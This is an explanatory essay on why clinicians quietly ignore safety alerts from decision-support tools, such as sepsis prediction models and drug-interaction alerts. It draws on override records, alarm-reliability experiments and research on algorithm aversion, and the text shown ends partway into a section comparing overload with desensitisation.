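# When people quietly stop using a safety-relevant AI tool, and what that reveals

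## What silent disuse is and why organisations miss it

A decision aid is software that gives a person a warning, score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use decision aids to catch dangerous prescriptions and early signs of severe infection, and courts, carmakers and software teams have their own. People often respond to these tools with silent disuse, which means they ignore the tool or stop using it while it stays switched on, without reporting why.

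A nurse on a hospital ward might open a patient's electronic record to enter a temperature and see a pop-up warning that the patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse has just left the bedside and has other patients waiting, and closes the warning with one click, in about a second. The hospital's database records the time, the patient's number and that the system delivered a sepsis alert. A manager who later counts these records may well conclude that the alert is working.

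The scene is made up, but clinicians do close alerts at about that speed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners closed 26% of the hospital pop-ups in under two seconds and 67% in under three. The data did not cover bedside nurses. Elias and colleagues could not rule out that practised readers were taking in familiar messages that fast, but they thought habit was a more likely explanation for the quickest clicks.

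### Four hard cases

An alert is a message that a decision aid shows someone unasked. Overriding an alert means dismissing it or continuing with the action it warned against, so the nurse's click is an override. The click alone doesn't show whether it was also silent disuse. It was if she cleared the box without taking in the warning and gave no reason. If she read the warning, weighed it against what she had just seen at the bedside and disagreed, she used the decision aid and rejected its advice.

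An alert that someone acknowledges but does not act on is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, count it as an override. But Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, counted a reminder as accepted once the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. The sensible rule is to go by what the person did next. Someone who clicks "acknowledge" only to clear the screen has overridden the alert.

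Even then, inaction may be correct. In the small trial reported in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, clinicians acknowledged all 48 alerts, but some only after the patient had received the full set of treatments. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care clinicians had opened, and found that the clinicians went straight on to the patient's record after only a third of them. Most of the alerts gave information without a recommendation, so there was often nothing in particular to do.

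The third case is a tool that nobody opens, such as a risk calculator behind a menu. It raises no alert, so there is nothing to override. If the doctor knows about the calculator and has quietly given up on it, this is the purest and least visible form of silent disuse. Usage telemetry, the automatic record of when a tool ran, what it showed and what the user then did, has no entry for the times nobody opened it. To find the gap, someone has to count the occasions that called for the tool, whether or not anybody used it. They also have to leave out people the tool never reached. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, cite a case in which software wrote up patients' medical histories but overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them, so the doctors had not given up on the software.

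In the last case, the hospital has switched the tool off. This is decommissioning, an open decision by the organisation that normally has a date and someone who can explain it.

These cases can all involve workarounds, which are unofficial ways of getting the work done that satisfy or avoid the tool without using it as intended. One of the Duke pop-ups prompted doctors to enter a patient's weight before placing any orders. A doctor who typed in a guess to get past it would be working around the alert, and the database would show a completed field.

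### Sepsis, and why its alarms are so often false

Sepsis recurs throughout the evidence because many hospitals have installed alerts for it. It occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* gives estimates of 1.7 million cases a year in the United States and up to 270,000 deaths, with mortality rising by about 8% for each hour that treatment is late. Treatment is fairly standard (blood cultures, antibiotics, intravenous fluids and close monitoring), but sepsis is difficult to recognise. Fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing can be early signs, but they also occur in patients who are in pain, recovering from surgery or ill with something else. Staff have to tell these patients apart under heavy workloads, which *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service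 Trusts* lists among the obstacles to timely care in English hospitals.

How well an alert for such a condition performs depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are true cases. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people the tool checks.

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis, a base rate of 2%. With a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 16 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis (10%). Staff therefore receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are real, a positive predictive value of 14%. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same tool flags 160 true cases and 80 false ones, so two in three alerts are real. A vendor can truthfully advertise 80% sensitivity to both units, but nurses in the first learn that about six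 in seven alerts are wrong.

Yields can be even lower in practice. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, nurses completed 503 follow-up checks after automated alerts, and their own scoring indicated a concern about sepsis in 40 of them (8%). In a second group of patients, it did so in 12 of 532. These figures are a fair measure of how often an alert looked right to the nurse answering it, but they only approximate the positive predictive value because a nurse's score is not a diagnosis.

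### Disuse among the other failures of automation

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when an operator stops monitoring a system because it usually works. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who have to work with it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

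They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many false alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases without considering the base rate. The same arithmetic applies to the first hospital unit above. Disuse therefore describes behaviour without judging the user. Silent disuse is a narrower idea than theirs because the tool must still be running and nobody can have said why they ignore it.

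Hospital researchers more often speak of alert fatigue, a fall in people's response to alerts that they attribute to the number, repetition or low relevance of those alerts. Ancker and colleagues point out that the term covers two mechanisms. One is overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more they are exposed to it. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, and desensitisation calls for retiring or redesigning old ones. Few researchers say how they would recognise either. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. A high override rate is often taken as proof of fatigue, but a rate that was high from the first day doesn't show that response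 has fallen.

### Why nobody hears about it

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when a product or organisation lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) explained that he had treated exit as "generally costless" in the absence of loyalty, whereas voice takes time and effort.

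On a hospital ward, dismissing an alert takes much less effort than complaining about it. At Duke, Elias and colleagues found that clinicians needed a median of about two and a half seconds to cancel a pop-up, and about seven when they had to type a response or pick one from a menu. To make a real complaint, a nurse has to find out who owns the alert, describe the problem and follow it up, all on a shift with no time set aside for it, so it is not surprising that most people just click. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode a blood-pressure alert 742 times and left 98 free-text comments. The comments were informative (some explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, for instance), whereas the most popular menu choice was that the doctor would measure the blood pressure again.

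In an ordinary market, a business at least notices when customers leave, because its revenue falls. But a sepsis alert keeps firing at the same rate even if every nurse ignores it, so the count of delivered alerts doesn't show that they have stopped using it. Hirschman contrasted the "bareness and blankness of silent exit" with the detail people provide when they speak up, which he called voice. He thought voice was most valuable where producers are still learning how to meet a need, as makers of predictive software for hospitals surely are.

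Hirschman expected safety problems to bring out voice, his term for complaint. Diners quietly abandon a product that tastes worse, but they protest about one that is a health hazard. Sepsis alerts exist for safety, so a bad one should provoke complaints. It probably doesn't because a false alarm feels like a nuisance rather than a hazard to the person who dismisses it. The danger is that users occasionally dismiss a true alert along with the false ones, and don't know which one it was. Hirschman's account of free riding also applies, because everyone on the ward would benefit from a better alert but only the person who complains spends time on it. Each person therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to complain.

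### Goal mismatch and three things that resemble it

People may ignore a tool because of a goal mismatch, meaning that designers built it to predict or promote something other than what its users are trying to achieve. Reinmund and colleagues call this "mismatched objectives". In their child welfare example, case workers may care most about whether a child is in immediate danger, while the software predicts the long-term risk that someone will refer the family again. They suggest that such mismatches often arise when managers settle on the prediction target early, around aims such as long-term savings.

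A thought experiment distinguishes goal mismatch from other causes of disuse. If a tool made no errors, gave its output at the right moment and added no work, but the user still had a reason to set it aside, then the tool's goal would differ from the user's. For example, even a perfect forecast of whether a child will be re-referred would not settle whether that child is safe tonight.

Inaccuracy alone does not meet this criterion, because better predictions would fix it. Reinmund and colleagues mention a hospital that changed a blood test while introducing a warning system for deteriorating patients, so the new results no longer matched the scale the model was built for. The system was designed to achieve what the staff wanted. An organisation can check accuracy separately by running a tool in shadow mode, which means recording its output without showing it to users.

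Bad timing is a separate problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt for doctors to check a new patient's home medicines, which fires if the doctor opens that step before the pharmacist has finished. Poor fit with the work means that an alert reaches the wrong person or interrupts a more urgent task. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed a sepsis alert for both of these reasons, and also because it was badly timed, coming when the patient was already being evaluated.

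These faults are sometimes hard to tell apart. Two people can agree on what sepsis is and still disagree about how many false alarms one early catch is worth. A hospital that fears missed cases will choose a low threshold, while a nurse with five patients might prefer a higher one. The many alerts that result look like inaccuracy, but they partly reflect a disagreement about priorities. Whether disuse is evidence of a goal mismatch at all is a separate and harder question, because any of these faults can lead someone to dismiss an alert.

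### How seldom anyone counts

Clinical trials ought to be the best place to learn how much people use decision aids, since a trial has a protocol, a budget and staff to collect data. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, searched for trials published between January 2000 and August 2020 in which clinicians were free to ignore the tool. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible trials (12.4%) reported how often clinicians used the tool as a proportion of the times they could have.

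A reporting guideline published in 2011 instructed researchers to include this figure for digital health tools, but it made no detectable difference. The share of trials reporting the figure was 11.9% up to that year (24 of 201) and 13.2% afterwards (32 of 242). The two counts add up to 56, one more than the review's total, so Kouri and colleagues have miscounted a trial. Correcting the error would change one of the percentages by about half a point, which would not affect the conclusion.

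Where trials did report uptake, it averaged 34.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.2% to 47.1%. The average deserves little weight as a forecast for any particular tool, because almost all of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance. The choice of denominator matters more:

| What the trial counted | Average uptake |
|---|---|
| Events, such as alerts answered | 26.1% |
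| Patients or visits for which someone used the tool | 32.9% |
| Clinicians who used the tool at least once | 65.6% |

A hospital could report that two thirds of its doctors "use" a tool even if the tool goes unused in most of the cases it was meant for.

The low uptake figures in these trials include people who never started using the tool and people who may have explained why they didn't use it, so they don't measure silent disuse alone. True use may well be lower than the figures suggest, however. The tool's developers co-authored 48 of the 55 trials, and Kouri and colleagues expected researchers to be more willing to publish uptake figures when they were favourable. In an exploratory analysis, they found that uptake tended to be higher when the team had checked beforehand that the necessary patient data existed and were good enough, or had dealt with other obstacles to the behaviour it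 wanted, such as the cost of a medicine. Neither of these steps concerned the content of the advice or the design of the screen.

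## When ignoring a warning is reasonable: theory and laboratory tests

A nurse who closes a sepsis alert unread may be careless, or she may have learned that these alerts almost never help her. Judging her fairly takes some standard for when an alert deserves an answer. A simple one is that people should answer an alert when

q × B > c

where q is the chance that answering changes the patient's care for the better, B is the benefit to the patient if it does, and c is the cost of checking. B and c need a common unit, whether that is money, minutes or lives. If checking can itself do harm, for instance by leading a doctor to give antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them, that harm counts towards c.

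### True alerts that change nothing

The positive predictive value overstates q whenever staff already know about some of the true cases. For example, a sepsis alert is correct but useless if the patient is already on the right antibiotics.

If an alert helps only by revealing sepsis, q is at most p × (1 − k), where p is the predictive value and k is the fraction of flagged sepsis cases that staff already suspect. In the invented hospital unit, p is 14%. If staff already suspect half of the flagged sepsis cases, q is at most 7%, and it is lower if some alerts come too late to matter.

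For sepsis models, k is probably large, since some of their input data exist only because a clinician was already worried. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a model that appears accurate when researchers include predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis, when someone already suspected it.

That model is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic builds into its hospital record system. An earlier Michigan study provides the counts needed to estimate q. The researchers reviewed 38,455 past hospitalisations and treated a score of 6 or more as an alert, which happened in 6,971 of them. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709. In 183 of those 843, the patient had not received timely antibiotics, meaning antibiotics before sepsis or within three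 hours after it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports the 183 at the same threshold of 6, so the counts can be used in one calculation. The last column assumes three minutes for each check.

| Flagged hospitalisations | Number | Alerts per case | Checking time per case |
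|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 8 | 25 minutes |
| With sepsis and no timely antibiotics | 183 | 38 | 114 minutes |

The predictive value is therefore 12%, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports. Staff had given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 flagged cases, so k is 78% and q is only about 2.6%.

The 2.6% is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, because it assumes one check per hospitalisation and that all 183 alerts came early enough to help. The researchers' own workload estimates were worse. Clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients per eventual case of sepsis if the alert fired only once per patient, and 109 if they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 and looked for sepsis in the next four hours. At three minutes each, 109 checks take nearly five and a half hours.

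However, "timely" included antibiotics given up to three hours after sepsis, so an earlier warning might still have helped some of the 660. Epic also argued that a low threshold catches patients who are deteriorating for other reasons, and the three minutes a nurse spends finding one of them are useful.

Jercich understates the model's performance in one respect, describing the 183 missed patients it flagged as 7% of the sepsis patients clinicians had missed, when they are 7% of all the sepsis patients. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model didn't flag received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 684 who did not. Including the 183, about 867 patients received antibiotics late or not at all, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

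### Why it can still be right to answer every alert

Answering alerts can be worthwhile even if only one in 38 is useful, because a late diagnosis of sepsis can kill. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality, half the estimate quoted earlier. If 15% of these patients would otherwise die, the 4% is a relative increase, and a useful alert brings treatment forward by one hour, then each useful alert lowers the risk of death by 0.6 percentage points. Preventing one death therefore takes about 167 useful alerts, which means answering some 6,350 alerts over 317 hours. At $50 per hour of staff time, this costs about $16,000 per life saved, which almost any hospital would consider good value.

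B is the weak point in this sum, because the 4% comes from comparing patients treated at different speeds, and doctors don't choose at random whom to treat first. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments*, a Norwegian study of 24 emergency departments, found that 13.6% of patients who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, against 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours. Prompt antibiotics are very unlikely to have caused the extra deaths. Doctors probably treated the sickest patients first. This kind of selection can distort any estimate of how much an hour's delay matters, including the 4%.

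A bigger problem is that a hospital can't buy three extra minutes of a nurse's attention during a shift. The minutes come out of another patient's care, so c is the good she would have done with them. On the assumptions above, about one check in 6,350 prevents a death, and she should skip the check if spending three minutes on her other patients would do more good than that. This is plausible when someone in the next bed is struggling to breathe, but not on a quiet night. c also rises with the number of alerts, because once her slack time is gone, each check takes time from other patients. A nurse who answers alerts when she has time and dismisses them when she doesn't may be following the rule quite closely, although some of the patients she skips will have sepsis.

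Epic's reply to the Michigan study was partly about c. The company said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that ward nurses and attending doctors should have a higher one. That is fair, because a rapid response team exists to check deteriorating patients. But a higher threshold does not necessarily fix q. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* evaluated a sepsis model at thresholds from 8 to 10, where it raised fewer false alarms. Clinicians had ordered antibiotics or a blood culture a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high, and the model could have identified only 12.9% to 19.7% of patients usefully ahead of clinicians. Raising the threshold made the alerts more accurate but later, so staff already knew about more of the true cases.

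The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, ranks patients by risk much better than the first. The usual measure is how often a model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it. This was 63% for the first version in the Michigan study, and 82% to 92% for the second across the four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The researchers still found a low predictive value and a high alert burden, and recommended that hospitals find ways to silence some alerts.

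The cleanest way to learn whether alerts change care is to hide some at random. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes an emergency department that did this with 598 patients, showing alerts to the staff treating 285 of them and silencing alerts for the other 313. Patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts, so q was not zero there. But a US government review, AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, found no demonstrated effect of sepsis prediction tools on adults' care, length of stay or mortality, though it rated the evidence as low in strength or insufficient.

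### Acting on an alert and trusting silence

An alert system also affects what people do when it is silent. Meyer suggested in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong and therefore not checking for oneself. Meyer later developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, alongside an analysis of how people ought to respond to warnings.

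In principle, false alarms should damage compliance, because they make the next alarm less believable. Missed events should damage reliance, because they show that silence can't be trusted. The two can differ on a ward, where a nurse might dismiss every sepsis alert and still feel reassured about the patients who have none. The Michigan counts give little reason for that reassurance, since sepsis occurred in 5.4% of hospitalisations without an alert (1,709 of 31,484), only slightly below the 6.6% rate for all hospitalisations.

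In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested the distinction by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no aid, and a second had an audible alert that was always right. The third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots whether their alert was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

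| | No aid | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges when calm | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

The delays fit Meyer's account of compliance. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, hardly faster than pilots with no alert, and then spent several more seconds checking that the alarm was real. Pilots who expected misses looked at once, but they spent more of their calm periods watching the gauges, which left less attention for the target search. Every group caught every failure under low workload, but when the pilots were busy, both groups with an imperfect alert did worse than the group with none. The percentages are imprecise because they come from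 few failures and about ten pilots per group, but workload clearly mattered, as expected from the decision rule.

Studies from the same laboratory reached different conclusions about how separate compliance and reliance are. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two drone simulations with 32 and 24 people. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

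*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) then reported a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long, contained a failure. One version of the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. Because it never missed a failure, students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But their joystick control was worse than that of students with a perfect alarm, even on trials when nothing sounded, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Another version missed 32 failures but never gave a false alarm. Students with this version distinguished failures from normal readings more accurately than students with the false alarms, who did worse than students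 with no alarm.

False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to damage only reliance. Yet the students who had frequent false alarms kept responding, reporting a failure after 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. The alarm burdened them mainly with extra checking, which a count of ignored alerts would not include.

### Matching the response rate to the odds

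People adjust how often they respond to an alarm, but not in the way the decision rule recommends. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true, for example. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, also reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly.

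If the alarms look alike and q, B and c don't change, the minority had the better strategy, because either every alarm is worth answering or none is. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

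Matching makes more sense when these assumptions don't hold. Real alerts differ from one another, and a nurse who answers one in eight might be choosing the patients who worry her, or answering when she has time. Someone who keeps answering a few alerts will also notice if the alerts improve.

If staff really do choose at random which alerts to answer, they will miss most of the sepsis cases the tool flags. At Michigan's predictive value of 12%, staff who matched would answer about one alert in eight, including only about 102 of the 843 flagged sepsis cases, or 4% of all sepsis cases in the hospital. The records would contain the same 12% response rate if staff had carefully picked out the right patients, so the rate alone isn't enough to judge whether their behaviour was sensible.

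People can also respond too much to warnings. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted to how informative the light was, but they kept responding to a worthless one until the end.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it fail

The alarm studies concern repeated warnings, whereas research on algorithm aversion examines whether people will let a statistical model make a forecast at all. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had volunteers predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. Volunteers who first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were were less willing to stake their bonus on the model than those who had not seen it perform. This was true even of volunteers who had seen the model beat the human forecaster.

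Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people advice on numerical estimates and described it as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Laypeople adjusted their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Professional forecasters discounted it, which made them less accurate.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly measured trust in advice that people had not yet seen fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happened after people had seen it fail. Hospital staff might appreciate a new tool at first, but they are professionals and see its false alarms within days, so the evidence on aversion is probably the better guide to what they do next.

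Giving up on the model was a mistake for Dietvorst's volunteers because the human forecasts were worse. But a nurse who ignores a sepsis alert isn't necessarily choosing a worse forecast, since she can see the patient and may have information that the model lacks. The model's errors are also evidence about q. Aversion becomes a bias when people penalise those errors more heavily than a colleague's, and a high dismissal rate doesn't show whether they do.

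### What happens when the software holds back

If too many low-value messages drive people away, an obvious remedy is to send fewer. Two experiments have tested how people respond when software abstains, meaning that it declines to give advice on some cases.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 online volunteers who each made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the middle four. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

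On the last two decisions, where both groups received advice, participants with high self-rated financial skill accepted the advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% if it had not. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes abstained (68% against 73%). The same pattern did not appear when participants were divided by actual skill.

The most relevant result for silent disuse is that confident participants who always received advice became less likely to accept it when their first answer was wrong. They initially accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time, but later only 41%, even though the AI made no mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement, which amounts to a rising c.

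That explanation needs more support. The decline was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), and the measured reduction in mental effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point gap in acceptance. Some refusals were also sensible, because each question had two good answers and the AI recommended the second to anyone who had already picked the first. Those participants had nothing to gain by switching.

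*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on 259 clinicians and found that it has its own drawback. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with acute breathing failure, described in written summaries based on real records. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. Clinicians handled three cases without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions. For others, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

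| Decisions where the AI was unhelpful | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI, but clinicians still missed many more of the treatments that patients needed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the model's deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In Meyer's terms, they relied on a silence that carried no information. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid in practice and by only 2 among those who had. The researchers treated that comparison as exploratory, and the clinicians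 who had used decision aids also tended to be older and were more often physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

Suppressing the least useful sepsis alerts might keep experienced staff reading the rest, but it could also make some of them less watchful of patients the software no longer flags. A hospital would have to measure both effects.

### From an hour in the laboratory to months on a ward

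These experiments were short. The finance decisions took about 15 minutes, the clinicians' cases about 20, and the 80 gauge trials 40. A decline in acceptance within 15 minutes is suggestive, but it can't show whether people would later settle at a lower level, give up entirely or recover after a night's sleep. The volunteers also worked alone, whereas new employees may hear from colleagues that everyone ignores the pop-up.

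The alarms were also correct far more often than many hospital alerts. Bliss and colleagues' least reliable alarms were true 25% of the time, twice the rate at Michigan. In the gauge experiment, even the alarm prone to false alarms was right 56% of the time, because failures occurred on half of the trials. Researchers in this field often report reliability, the share of all events that a system classifies correctly, and Wickens and colleagues estimated that automation stops being useful below about 70%. The tool in the invented hospital unit with the 2% base rate would easily pass this test because it classifies 898 of 1,000 patients correctly, even though six in seven of its alerts are false.

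Feedback also differed. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students quickly learned how good the alarm was. A nurse who dismisses an alert may never find out whether the patient had sepsis, particularly if the patient moves to another ward. The finance experiment was closer to hospital work in this respect, but its participants had nothing like a nurse's responsibility for the outcome. That responsibility could lead a nurse to answer more alerts than the odds justify, or to click "acknowledge" just to protect herself.

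Above all, the volunteers couldn't avoid the tool. The experimenters showed them each alarm or piece of advice, so the studies measure how people respond to a tool they still see. On a ward, people can stop reading the alerts, and then they also stop learning about them. If a software update in March halves the false alarms, a nurse who stopped reading in January has no reason to notice. Her decision may have been right when she made it, but she could keep following it long after the false alarm rate has fallen.

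## Records of overridden prescribing alerts

The laboratory experiments lasted an hour at most, but some hospitals have years of records on how doctors responded to prescribing alerts. These alerts appear when someone orders a drug electronically and the software finds a possible problem, such as an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous interaction with another drug.

### From the order to the log

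Suppose a doctor orders codeine for a patient whose record lists a morphine allergy. The software checks the order against rules that the hospital bought from a vendor or wrote itself. One rule puts codeine and morphine in the same drug class, so a pop-up warns of a possible allergic reaction and pauses the order. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the alert and pick a reason from a menu.

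*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a drug allergy alert system at a large hospital in Alabama. The system's records include, for each alert, the drug, the recorded allergy, the patient's past reaction, whether the doctor accepted or overrode the alert, and the reason given.

*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) uses a flowchart to set out the steps in responding to an alert. The doctor has to read the alert, understand it, weigh the drug's risks against its benefits and then click the intended button. An override can result from a mistake at any of these steps or from doing them all correctly, and the log entry may look the same either way.

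Some systems let doctors continue without clicking on the alert. At a hospital in Seoul, for example, the warning appears as a line of text under the order. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) therefore had to infer overrides from orders that doctors left unchanged.

### An old range and some newer figures

Researchers often say that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, who found nine papers with override rates, all published between 2000 and 2004. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, from December 2025, still quotes the range but credits it to a different team.

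Each end of the range describes one kind of alert in one place. The 49% is the override rate for allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital at the start of a five-year record, and that rate later reached 73%. The 96% is for alerts about moderately serious drug interactions in primary care. The range leaves out some lower figures in the review, including 27% for serious overdose warnings.

Newer estimates vary just as widely. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and reported an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reported an average of 79.8% for the same type of alert, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy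 alerts in 2023.

Much of this variation depends on how a hospital sets up its alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%, for an overall rate of 33%. The hospital could change its overall override rate considerably by moving alerts between levels, even if its doctors were no more or less attentive.

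### Rising override rates

The longest of these records comes from two academic medical centres in Boston. In *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2016) analysed 611,192 allergy alerts and found that the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The share of alerts doctors accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

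The override rate may have risen because the alerts changed, rather than because doctors grew tired of them. Doctors overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats, so a growing share of repeats would have raised the overall rate even if doctors treated each kind as before. But that share would have had to grow by about 35 percentage points to explain the whole increase, which seems unlikely. Opioids also made up a growing share of allergy alerts at one of the hospitals, but doctors overrode opioid alerts only about five percentage points more often than alerts for other drugs, so this can't explain much of the increase either. It is therefore plausible that doctors did become somewhat less responsive to alerts.

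The Seoul record is shorter but follows the same doctors throughout. Cha and colleagues analysed 2.7 million alerts to 993 doctors over the 18 months after the hospital introduced its new record system. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, even though the pop-ups had been removed. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. This fits both main explanations of alert fatigue, since these doctors had more messages to sort through and more time to get used to them.

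### Overload or desensitisation?

Ancker and colleagues tested these two explanations, overload and desensitisation, against each other. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

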